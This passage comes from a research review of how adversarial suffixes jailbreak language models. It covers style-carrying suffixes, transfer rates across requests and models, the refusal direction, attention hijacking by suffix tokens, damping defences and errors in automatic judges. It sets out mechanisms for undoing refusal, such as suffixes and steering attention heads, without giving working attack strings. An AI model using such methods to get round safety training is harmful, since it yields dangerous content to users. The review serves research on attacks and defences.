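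### How much a new network can learn from them

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found the same mixture of recognisable shapes and weak general content. They cut universal perturbations into patches and tested each patch separately. The patches that worked best contained something a person could recognise as the target class, such as a bird's head. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways or up, while image-specific perturbations did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

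Park and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on ten broad ImageNet classes and found that a new network learned less from universal perturbations than from image-specific ones, despite the universal perturbations' recognisable patterns. A network trained on image-specific perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.2% for one trained on universal perturbations and 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell as more images shared each perturbation, from between 57% and 61% with two to eight images to about 34% with 16 and 19% with 256.

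Part of the drop may come from repetition, because a network that sees the same pattern many times can memorise it without learning anything that applies to photographs. But universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks, and repetition in a training set can't explain that. So they act as features, but carry only a small part of the predictive signal that Ilyas and colleagues found.

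Superposition is one proposed explanation for why a pattern can strongly affect one network but have little effect on another. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular, and activating one feature slightly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) points out that an attacker can add up these side effects. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "sea lion" by 0.1, and a perturbation activates each of them by 0.1. Together they contribute 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to "sea lion", as much as if that feature were fully active.

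The overlaps between features differ from network to network, and so do the perturbations that exploit them. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks whose feature arrangements they could control. As these arrangements became more alike, the rate at which perturbations transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98%. They present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability.

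Their analysis also closely links the feature account to the geometric one. In their networks, the best perturbation follows the normal to the decision boundary, which is the difference between two class directions. Moving across the boundary is therefore the same as adding evidence for the other class. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) draws a similar link for real classifiers and interprets the shared geometry of their boundaries as a sign that they rely on simple, brittle features.

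### Suffixes that carry a response style

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models. They had a model rewrite its answers to 1,000 harmless prompts in a single style, either as poems or point by point. From this material, which contained nothing harmful, they derived suffixes that make a model answer in that style. They then added each suffix to 500 other harmless prompts, to see whether the style carried over, and to 520 harmful requests, to see whether the model still refused.

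| Model | Style of the suffix | Harmless prompts answered in that style | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Poem | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Point by point | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Poem | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Point by point | 88.4% | 88.3% |

The Llama-2 results are easier to interpret because that model answered no harmful requests without a suffix. Mistral-7B has weaker refusal training and might have answered some of them anyway. On Llama-2, a suffix that only encodes a harmless format undid refusal on two thirds of the requests. The poem suffix imposed its style just as reliably but didn't undo any refusals, so control over style isn't enough to jailbreak the model.

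Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by dominance, which they measure with the same correlation as the image study. They correlated the model's final activation for the request and suffix together with its activation for each part alone. They first tested suffixes made of vectors, which a user could not type, on Llama-2. With the poem-style suffix, the correlation was 0.95 for the request and 0.54 for the suffix. With the point-by-point suffix, it was 0.47 for the request and 0.78 for the suffix. A suffix that GCG found for one request scored 0.73, against 0.57 for the request, while a meaningless string scored 0.01.

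These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. When a model is about to refuse a harmful request, its final activation reflects the coming refusal. If the suffix fails, the model is still about to refuse, so its activations with and without the suffix will be similar for that reason alone. A high correlation with the request may therefore result from the refusal rather than cause it.

Another, simpler explanation for the gap between the styles is that a point-by-point answer tends to open with a number, which replaces the usual opening of a refusal, whereas a model can easily decline in verse. If so, the experiment would be evidence that refusal is shallow in the sense that it depends mostly on the first few tokens of a response.

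Zhao and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from suffixes derived from harmful material and looking for styles in them. Two vector suffixes made Llama-2 repeat itself or write in the style of a BASIC program on 54% to 63% of harmless prompts, and each led it to answer about 90% of harmful requests. A third, which induced storytelling, imposed its style on at most 29% of harmless prompts but undid refusal on 93.5% of harmful requests, so the storytelling probably wasn't what disabled refusal. The researchers picked out suffixes with a visible style and acknowledge that others had none, so these results show that a suffix can both impose a style and undo refusal, but not that this is typical.

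Fine-tuning on a style can also make a model answer harmful requests, without any suffix. After training on 1,000 harmless point-by-point answers, GPT-4o answered 72.7% of harmful requests, up from 0%. The figure was 4.9% after training on poems and 0.5% after training on ordinary harmless answers.

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, found a milder form of the effect in ordinary wording. They removed phrases such as "create a list of" from 2,134 harmful requests and compared 36 models' answers to both versions. Of these models, 32 gave more harmful answers when the phrase was included. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless lists or poems weakened refusal mainly for harmful requests in the same style. Poems may have looked nearly safe in the other study because the damage shows when the request itself asks for a poem.

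### Where the two accounts predict different things

The feature account predicts that a suffix will transfer whenever it outweighs the request, however complex refusal is. Suppose a model answers when its evidence for answering exceeds its evidence for refusing. A request about weapons and a request about fraud might each score 6 for refusal, through internal checks that don't overlap. A suffix that adds 8 to the evidence for answering would still work on both.

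The checks all feed into the same final comparison, which is a single number. If researchers removed one direction late in the network and refusal vanished, they might have found that comparison and missed the many checks that feed it. So where in the network a direction matters is as important as how many directions there are.

The feature account has its own problem with text, because the model must still understand the request to answer it. With the BASIC suffix, the correlation with the request was only 0.17, yet the model still answered most requests, so it must have kept their content in a form that the correlation doesn't measure. Under the feature account, then, the suffix has to outweigh the signs of harm but leave the subject matter intact, which is already close to suppressing a refusal signal.

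Several measurements could still tell the accounts apart:

- **The reading along the refusal direction.** If refusal depends on that direction alone, the point-by-point suffix should lower the reading on Llama-2 and the poem suffix should not. If both lower it equally, something else must explain why only one of them works.
- **Restoring the reading.** Researchers can leave the suffix in place and put back the component it removed. A low-dimensional account predicts that refusal returns. If the model keeps answering, the suffix has another route.
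- **Harmless padding.** Adding harmless detail to a request should weaken a suffix that works by outweighing it. If only the refusal reading matters, padding that leaves the reading unchanged should make no difference.
- **Answers to harmless prompts.** A dominant feature should alter these as well, as the BASIC suffix did. A suffix that only suppresses refusal should leave them mostly alone.

Existing results don't settle whether the feature account is right. Arditi and colleagues analyzed one suffix on one model with 1.8 billion parameters. The suffix was the only one of 100 that they singled out as working across a wide range of requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that strong suffixes dominate the model's attention, which fits the feature account but could also be how a suffix suppresses a refusal signal.

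*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) breaks activations down into large sets of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It measures the overlap between two inputs by dividing the number of strongly active features they share by the number strongly active in either. The overlap averaged 0.36 between suffixes built on different models and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. Suffixes thus seem to activate some of the same features, but we can't tell from the overlap alone whether those features outweigh the request or switch refusal off.

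## Measurements of how often suffixes transfer between prompts

Both accounts predict that suffixes will transfer, so a high success rate alone isn't enough to choose between them. Data on which suffixes work on which requests is more useful, because researchers can then look for what the vulnerable requests have in common and what the strong suffixes do to the model's activations.

### A grid of suffixes and requests

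Ball and colleagues collected the most detailed data of this kind. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that spans ten categories of harm, and four open models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. In the final version of the paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2026, they ran 100 separate GCG searches for each request, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. Their main analysis covers only transfer, because it paired each suffix with the 99 requests other than the one it was optimized for, or 990,000 pairs per model. They used a larger language model, Llama-3-70B, to classify whether each response was a jailbreak.

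Some requests are vulnerable to many more suffixes than others, and some suffixes work on more requests than others. Suffixes succeed on a larger share of requests for Vicuna and Qwen than for the two Llama models. These results exclude requests that the model answers without any suffix, so a request that many suffixes work on isn't simply one that the model never refused.

A few suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. This suggests that the search found suffixes that work across requests but were too weak for that particular one, rather than suffixes that exploit details of the original request.

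Most suffixes are not general, though. Ball and colleagues ran a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B with 20 requests that the model refused without a suffix. Ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded in 552 of 40,000 suffix-request pairs, or 1.4%, even counting the request each suffix was built for. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* that fewer than 10% of the suffixes built for one request on one open model work broadly. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that universality scores on Gemma 2 varied widely. An account of transfer therefore has to explain why only a minority of suffixes work widely.

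### Three measurements for each pair

Ball and colleagues looked for an explanation by comparing the model's activations with and without the suffix. Here v is the refusal direction, aᵢ is the activation at the end of request i alone, and aᵢⱼ is the activation when suffix j follows the request. They took all activations at the layer where the refusal direction has the strongest effect on behaviour, and computed three quantities.

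The alignment of the request with the refusal direction, which they call "refusal connectivity", is

sᵢ = aᵢ · v

The push is how far the suffix moves the activation back along that direction:

Δᵢⱼ = aᵢ · v − aᵢⱼ · v

The orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions combined. With p(a) for the projection of a onto the refusal direction, it is

δᵢⱼ = ‖(aᵢⱼ − p(aᵢⱼ)) − (aᵢ − p(aᵢ))‖

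In the earlier example, v = (3, 4) and a suffix moves the activation from (6, 3) to (6, −2). The alignment is the dot product of v with the activation without the suffix, which is 18 + 12 = 30. With the suffix, the dot product is 18 − 8 = 10, so the push is 20. These figures are five times the earlier readings because v has length 5 and the formulas don't divide by it. Subtracting each activation's projection onto v leaves (2.4, −1.8) without the suffix and (4.8, −3.6) with it. The difference is (2.4, −1.8), which has length 3, so the orthogonal shift is 3.

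A real activation has thousands of dimensions, and the orthogonal shift combines movement in all but one direction into a single length. Two suffixes can therefore have the same orthogonal shift even if one moves the activation along a second direction that matters for refusal and the other moves it along one that doesn't.

### How well the measurements predict success

An initial comparison suggested that a suffix's success is related to how far it pushes harmful requests away from the refusal direction. For each model, the three most successful suffixes sharply reduced the requests' alignment with that direction, while the three least successful barely reduced it.

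Ball and colleagues then fitted logistic regressions to predict the odds that a suffix works on a request, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. On Qwen, the regression coefficient for the push was 2.59 per standard deviation, so a suffix with a push one standard deviation larger has about 13 times the odds of working (e^2.59 ≈ 13). For example, a 20% chance of success, or odds of 0.25, would become a 77% chance, or odds of 3.3. On Llama 3.2, the coefficient was 1.28, which multiplies the odds by only about 3.6.

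The table shows all the main coefficients converted in this way. The joint model includes the three measurements and their pairwise products. A factor below 1 means a higher value makes success less likely.

| | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, on its own | 1.4 (not significant) | 0.21 | 1.1 (not significant) | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Push, on its own | 13 | 18 | 35 | 3.6 |
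| Orthogonal shift, on its own | 4.2 | 1.1 | 13 | 2.9 |
| Alignment, joint model | 0.28 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Push, joint model | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 |
| Orthogonal shift, joint model | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| Variance explained by the joint model | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Variance explained when the identity of request and suffix is added | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

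A suffix can still be more likely to fail than succeed after its odds of success rise by a factor of 21. In the joint model, a typical pair on Qwen has a 2.9% chance of success, and one more standard deviation of push raises it to 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same step raises the chance from 0.14% to 0.41%. But a standard deviation is a different distance in each model. Suffixes for Llama 3.2 may vary less in how hard they push, in which case the small factor would be weak evidence of how much the refusal direction matters there.

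Alignment seems to have almost no effect on three of the models until the push enters the regression. The definitions suggest why. After the suffix, the activation's remaining product with v is sᵢ − Δᵢⱼ. If refusal depends only on this remainder, the log of the odds should have the form

c − k(sᵢ − Δᵢⱼ) = c − k·sᵢ + k·Δᵢⱼ

so alignment should count against success and push in favour of it, which are the signs that all four models have in the joint regression. Taken alone, alignment can appear irrelevant because a request that starts further along the refusal direction also gives the suffix more to remove.

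Vicuna is the exception, with a factor of 0.008, which means that one standard deviation more alignment divides the odds by about 128. Vicuna answers some harmful requests without any suffix, and the regression covers all 100 requests, unlike the plotted grids, so some of this large effect probably comes from requests that Vicuna hardly refuses.

The orthogonal shift is less consistently related to success. On its own, it correlates with success in every model, perhaps because a suffix that disturbs the activation a lot tends to move it in every direction, including back along v. Once the push is held constant, a larger orthogonal shift helps on Qwen and Llama 3.2 but hurts on Vicuna and Llama 2. If refusal depended on one direction alone, it should make no difference. Except on Llama 3.2, the effects are small next to that of the push, and with 990,000 pairs even a slight effect is statistically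 significant. A large shift might help when it disables something else that contributes to refusal, and hurt when it garbles the request so badly that the model can't give a useful answer. Because the measurement combines so many directions, the mixed signs aren't evidence for or against a second refusal direction.

These results are correlations and have the same weakness as those of Zhao and colleagues. A suffix that worked by some other route would also lower the reading along the refusal direction, because the model would no longer be about to refuse. Determining whether the lower reading is a cause or a symptom requires experiments that change the direction itself.

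In their one intervention on the requests, Ball and colleagues had Vicuna rephrase each request in ten ways. Versions more aligned with the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, or 0.6% and 3% of the variance. Some of the rephrasings also put the request in a hypothetical setting, which may weaken refusal for other reasons.

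### When the sets of broken requests should be nested

The simplest single-direction account makes a more specific prediction than these regressions test. Suppose a model refuses any request whose reading along the refusal direction is at least 4 and answers the rest. Requests A, B, C and D have readings of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and each suffix lowers all four readings by the same amount.

| Suffix | Push | Readings of A, B, C, D with the suffix | Requests broken |
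|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | A |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 | A, B |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | A, B, C |

Each set contains the one before it, so a stronger suffix would break every request that a weaker one breaks. If the requests were sorted by difficulty and the suffixes by strength, the filled cells of the grid would form a staircase. Suffixes that fail on their own request are consistent with this pattern. For example, if suffix 3 came from a search on D, it failed on D but still broke the three easier requests.

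Crossing sets, in which two suffixes each break a request the other can't, don't necessarily refute the single-direction account. Nesting also depends on the assumption that a suffix pushes all requests equally. Suppose suffix 4 lowers A's reading by 2 and B's by 1, to 3 and 5, so it breaks only A. Suffix 5 lowers A's reading by 0.5 and B's by 3, to 4.5 and 3, so it breaks only B. The sets cross even though the model still has one direction and one threshold.

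We should expect unequal pushes, since the shift a suffix produces varies with the request. Ball and colleagues allow for this by defining the push separately for every pair. Random variation in the model's answers and mistakes by the judge would also produce crossings.

Nested sets of broken prompts wouldn't prove that refusal depends on only one direction. A model could have two unrelated checks and answer only when both readings are below 4. If suffix 1 lowers both readings by 1.5 and suffix 2 lowers both by 2.5, suffix 2 breaks every prompt that suffix 1 breaks. Full rows and full columns are even weaker evidence, since an exam that tests two separate subjects, such as French and mathematics, also has hard questions and strong students.

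A better test would sort all pairs by the reading that remains after the suffix is added. If a single threshold determines whether a jailbreak succeeds, successes should lie below it and failures above it, and knowing the request or suffix should not improve the prediction. The joint regression comes close to this test. On Qwen, adding the identity of the request and suffix raises the explained variance from 0.69 to 0.84. On Llama 3.2, it raises it from 0.19 to 0.66, so most of what can be predicted there depends on something about particular requests and suffixes that the three measurements miss. The simple account therefore fits Qwen fairly well and Llama 3.2 poorly. Refusal in Llama 3.2 may involve more directions, or it may be determined at a different layer or token from the one Ball and colleagues measured. Jailbreaks also succeed so rarely on Llama 3.2 that any regression has few successes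 to fit.

### Whether the subject of the request matters

Among the 100 requests tested, the similarity of two requests says little about whether a suffix found for one will transfer to the other. If suffixes exploited the content of requests, they should transfer best to similar ones. Ball and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two requests' activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the joint regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity multiplied the odds of transfer by about 1.3 on Qwen and Llama 3.2 and by 1.9 on Llama 2, and slightly lowered them on Vicuna. Adding similarity raised the explained variance by at most 0.016. All 100 requests are short harmful questions, which limits how dissimilar any two of them can be.

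Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, tested the same point by holding back whole categories of harmful requests. For each of three small models, Akar used 20 requests from four categories to search for a single suffix, then tried it on 20 new requests from those categories and 20 from four other categories.

| Model | Requests used in the search | New requests, same categories | New requests, new categories |
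|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65% | 60% | 50% |

With 20 requests per cell, each request changes the success rate by five percentage points, so most of the differences between columns could be chance. Success rates did not collapse on unfamiliar subjects. In a second test, on 22 categories with one request from each, the suffix for Gemma-2-2B worked on 45.5% of the requests used in the search and 31.8% of unseen ones (7 of 22, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 53%). Without a suffix, the models in the thesis answered between 4.5% and 13.6% of such requests.

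These results support the second step of the argument from transfer to shallowness, that different requests share something the suffix disrupts. They don't show that what the requests share is specific to refusal. Akar also used 20 harmless English prompts to search for suffixes that make a model answer in German. On 30 new prompts, these suffixes worked 73% of the time on Gemma-2-2B, 80% on Qwen3-1.7B and 97% on Llama-3.2-3B, considerably more often than the suffixes against refusal.

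Some cross-prompt transfer is a by-product of instruction-following. Developers train chat models to follow an instruction whatever the rest of the prompt is about, so a sentence asking for an answer in German would transfer to nearly every prompt. That would not imply that the models' habit of answering English questions in English is a superficial layer over a German-speaking system. But refusal is supposed to hold against the user's wishes, so we still need to explain why it can be switched off in a similar way.

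### Transfer to other models

Suffixes transfer much less well between models than between requests. Later results support Meade and colleagues' 2024 findings. When Akar's suffix for Gemma-2-2B was moved to Gemma-2-9B, a larger model of the same generation, it worked on none of the 22 requests used in the search. In the test with four categories, it worked on 2 of 20. The German suffix also transferred poorly, with a 5% success rate on the 9B model, so the obstacle isn't specific to refusal. For injected instructions, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found one partial exception to the failure to transfer between model families. A suffix built on several tasks at once with a small Qwen model succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

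Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama 3.2. A threshold account would predict this asymmetry, because a suffix needs a stronger push to get past the more resistant model.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what makes two models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak, most of them not suffixes, to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each resulting prompt from each of 20 open models. They scored the answers for how harmful and useful they were. A jailbreak's strength on one model was the average score of that model's ten answers, and its success on another model depended on the best of that model's ten. To compare two models, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts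 in each model's activations and measured how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had poor transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. This raised one pair's similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42, and more of the imitating model's jailbreaks then worked on the model it imitated, which is evidence that the correlation is not a coincidence.

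They conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a flaw in how models represent text, and not merely because safety training fails to generalize. They measured similarity using harmless prompts so that the measure would not depend on refusal. The result therefore explains why the same jailbreak works on two models, but not how refusal works in either.

Wertheizer and colleagues found a strong positive link between similarity and transfer only within model families. They tested only GCG suffixes and compared activations on harmful requests. Within families, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Across families it was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have slightly less transfer. The two studies measured similarity on different prompts, at different layers and with different methods, and any of these differences could explain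 why their results disagree.

Wertheizer and colleagues also retrained five models so that their activations on harmful requests moved away from those of another model. The training used no suffixes, yet cross-prompt transfer on Mistral-7B fell from 51% to 1.8%. The training also pushed activations toward the refusal direction, so it may have worked simply by strengthening refusal, and the result does not prove that a shared geometry causes both kinds of transfer. The training did not protect equally against other attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of an automated method that rewords requests in readable language fell only from 50% to 42%.

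### Strong suffixes, small models and mistaken judges

Published rates often describe selected suffixes, which makes transfer look more common than it is. Suppose 100 suffixes each have a true success rate of 30%, and a researcher tests them all on the same 22 requests. The best one will probably work on at least 12 requests, or 55%, by luck alone. Retesting it on new requests corrects its rate but still reveals little about the typical suffix. The suffix analysis by Arditi and colleagues is vulnerable to the same problem because it uses one hand-picked suffix. Ball and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing all 10,000 suffixes per model.

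Their models are small (1 to 13 billion parameters) and old (released in 2023 and 2024). Outside researchers can't take the same measurements on closed commercial models, because GCG needs access to a model's weights. Extrapolating from these four models is also risky because models are trained differently. Meade and colleagues found models trained with preference optimization much harder to jailbreak than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. Vicuna, which had only supervised fine-tuning, fits that pattern, but Qwen was about as vulnerable even though its developers had added preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

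The automatic judges make mistakes too. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels. One was the JailbreakBench judge, whose instructions Ball and colleagues also used. On a set of 400 responses it had the lowest F1 score of the six, 81.2% compared with 92.5% for the best. (F1 is high only if a judge both finds most of the real jailbreaks and raises few false alarms.)

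On a harder set of 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, only 64.7% of the responses that this judge flagged were real jailbreaks. The published rates imply that it flagged 85 responses, of which 55 were among the 73 real jailbreaks and 30 were false alarms. The measured success rate would be 26%, fairly close to the true rate of 22%, because the 18 jailbreaks it missed offset many of the false alarms. But 48 of the 330 verdicts were wrong, which matters more for a grid, because finding nested or crossing sets depends on the individual cells.

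Ball and colleagues had reason to trust their judge more than this, because a research assistant checked 2,000 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.65% of them. Mu also ran the same instructions on a different language model, and the harder set left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Still, the research assistant disagreed with 27 verdicts, and even a small error rate can distort the measured rate of a rare event. If all 27 were jailbreaks that the judge had missed, then 1.9% of the 1,443 responses it had passed as safe in that sample were actually jailbreaks. By comparison, only 1.4% of the pairs in the separate test on Llama 3.2 were successes.

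Crude scoring methods make transfer look more common than it is. Angell and colleagues found that weak judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a jailbreak. Akar scored one set of responses with both a check for standard refusal phrases and a trained classifier. With the suffix for Gemma-2-2B, the answers to 14 of the 22 unseen requests contained no standard refusal phrases, but the classifier found harmful content in only 7.

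The classifier's count is the better measure of misuse risk, because an answer without harmful content doesn't help anyone do harm. It may be too strict for studying how refusal works, because it leaves out cases where the model stops refusing but gives a vague or incompetent answer. A model with two billion parameters may often be unable to give a better one.

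## Interventions that trace how a suffix acts inside the model

To separate the causes of a jailbreak from its symptoms, researchers change one part of the computation while the model runs and check whether the jailbreak still works. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this to the connections between the suffix and the tokens that follow it.

### The two paths from suffix to reply

Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. For each token, a head takes a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it, with weights that add up to 1, and adds the result to the token's activation.

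A token never receives information from later tokens. A jailbreak prompt consists of the request, the suffix and the chat template tokens, in that order, and the reply follows. The suffix therefore can't change any activation at the request's tokens, including anything the model computes there about harm. It can affect the reply only if the reply's tokens attend to it directly or if the template tokens pick up information from it and pass that on.

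The model predicts the first word of its reply from the activation at the last template token. The direct path can't influence that word, because no reply token exists yet.

### Cutting the link and copying across it

Ben-Tov and colleagues built 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each for a single request. They then tried the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

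To find the path these suffixes use, the researchers applied attention knockout, which cuts the connection between two groups of tokens. If a head at the last template token gives a weight of 0.2 to the request, 0.7 to the suffix and 0.1 to the other tokens, knockout sets the 0.7 to 0. The standard version then rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, so the request gets 0.67 and the other tokens get 0.33. Researchers then let the model write its reply, with nothing else changed, and check whether it still complies.

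Nearly all successful attacks failed once Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the link from the suffix to the template tokens. Much of this follows from the architecture. If the template tokens receive nothing from the suffix in any layer, the reply has to open almost exactly as it would have without a suffix, with a refusal. The experiment also showed that the direct path from the suffix to the reply, which stayed open, was hardly ever enough to reverse that refusal.

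In a further test, the researchers started the reply themselves with words of agreement, so the suffix no longer had to produce them. Cutting the link still made a difference, though it should have made none if the suffix only forced the first word. The template tokens evidently keep influencing the answer after it has begun, and a suffix has to change what they contribute.

Activation patching tests whether the activations at the same tokens are enough to make a jailbreak work. A researcher runs the model on a prompt where the jailbreak succeeds and saves the activations at chosen tokens. The researcher then runs the model on a prompt where the jailbreak fails and replaces the activations at the matching tokens with the saved ones. If the model now complies, the saved activations are enough. Patching only the template tokens turned most failed attacks into successful ones.

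Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that these suffixes work through the template tokens, but they show less about what happens there. In the example, knockout removed the suffix's contribution and also more than tripled the weight on the request. An attack might therefore fail after knockout because the model lost something the suffix added, or because it regained something the suffix had crowded out.

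### How strongly the suffix dominates

Ben-Tov and colleagues call the takeover of the template tokens "hijacking" and measure it with a dominance score. Attention weights alone would be a poor measure, since a token can have a large weight and carry almost no information. The score instead looks at the vectors that attention adds to the last template token. Write t for the total that attention adds there in one layer, and s for the part that comes from the suffix. The score rests on the dot product of the two:

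s · t

The suffix's dot product with the total attention output is large when the suffix contributes a long vector that points the same way as the total. Suppose the total is (3, 4), with (4, 2) coming from the suffix and (−1, 2) from all other tokens combined. The suffix's dot product with the total is 12 + 8 = 20, and that of the other tokens is −3 + 8 = 5. The two add up to 25, the squared length of the total, so the suffix accounts for 80% of what attention writes at that point.

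Suffixes with higher dominance tended to have higher universality scores. At layer 20 of the model's 26 layers, the correlation was 0.55 across about 1,200 suffixes. That is far too strong to be chance, but dominance at that layer accounts for only about 30% of the variation in universality.

Some of the rest probably depends on what the suffix writes to the template tokens, because the score measures only how much it writes. A suffix that makes a model answer in German or in verse may well dominate those tokens too, but the poem suffix that Zhao and colleagues tried on Llama-2 undid no refusals. Control over the template tokens seems necessary but not sufficient for a strong suffix.

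### Damping the strongest contributions

If suffixes depend on unusually strong contributions to the template tokens, weakening those contributions should make the suffixes fail. Ben-Tov and colleagues built a defence that scales down only the strongest attention contributions. Attack success fell from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24% on the three models they tested. Performance on ordinary tasks dropped by at most about two percentage points, so harmless prompts apparently depend little on contributions this strong.

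Damping was least effective on one model, where two fifths of the attacks still worked. Either the damping was too mild there or some suffixes don't need such strong contributions.

An ordinary GCG search doesn't account for the damping, so these figures apply to an attacker who doesn't know about it. An attacker who did know could search for suffixes against the defended model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing a defence on a fixed set of attack strings is flawed because real attackers adapt to the defence. The damping results are better evidence of how existing suffixes work than of how secure the defended model is.

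### What happens to the refusal direction

None of these experiments involves the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had earlier examined how one adversarial suffix affects it, in a small study on Qwen 1.8B. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the request was alone or with the random string. With the suffix, they looked much like activations on harmless requests.

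Arditi and colleagues then picked the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request. When the suffix was present, they attended mainly to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction largely disappeared. The random string had no comparable effect, which rules out the explanation that any extra text draws attention away from the request.

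This is the most direct account of how a suffix might switch off refusal, but the study measured these changes without intervening on them. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) later reported a similar shift, a loss of attention to the harmful request, which they describe as universal during jailbreak attacks.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* tests the effect of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention from later tokens than others do. They are often punctuation marks or the marker at the start of the prompt, and suffix tokens tend to become sinks too. Weakening the suffix sinks' influence reduced attack success by up to 84%, though the typical reduction may be much smaller, and strengthening their influence increased it. The paper attributes this to small disturbances that the sinks cause along the refusal direction, which add up over the layers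 until the model no longer registers the request as one to refuse. If that is right, the suffix not only draws attention away from the request but also pushes against refusal.

### Whether the signs of harm survive

A suffix that draws attention away from the request could remove every sign of harm from the tokens that follow, or only the signs that lead to refusal. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that many signs of harm survive. They studied Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B under several kinds of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes and readable prompts. From about 10,000 attempts, they kept only the 176 pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2 in which the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked version.

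One analysis measured how much each attention head contributed to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. About 20 heads in each model, most of them in the first four layers, contributed to refusal on plain harmful requests but much less under attack. A similar number, mainly in the middle layers, contributed more under attack.

Yin and colleagues then took plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak attached, and pushed the outputs of the suppressed heads against the refusal direction.

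| Heads changed | Harmful requests answered, Llama-3-8B | Harmful requests answered, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0% | about 0% |
| Eight of the suppressed heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| All of the suppressed heads (21 and 20) | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| The same number of random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

Interfering with eight attention heads in Llama-3, about 2% of the 416 that Yin and colleagues analyzed, is enough to undo refusal. They don't claim that real attacks work only in this way. The intervention doesn't show how many directions refusal has, because it moved every head's output along a single direction.

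Average activity in the middle-layer heads was 28% lower under attack than on plain harmful requests in Llama-3, and 44% lower in Llama-2. Much of the activity remained, and the researchers could use it to detect attacks. On SALAD-Bench, one of their sets of attack prompts, treating Gemma-2B's refusals as the detector gave an F1 score of 0.27 out of 1, while a simple reading of the model's internal activations, without any extra training, scored 0.98. They conclude that jailbreaks may bypass safety training rather than break it.

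It is less clear what these surviving signals represent. In the heads that became more active under attack, the extra activity came from the attack's tokens, not the request's. Attack tokens typically raised activity in these heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and lowered it in the suppressed heads by about as much. The request's tokens had much smaller effects, which were similar in both groups. The active heads may therefore be responding partly to text that looks like an attack. Yin and colleagues also selected these heads because their activity rose under attack, so the rise itself is expected. Their detector is less open to this objection because it uses a wider set of components, chosen for how they separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

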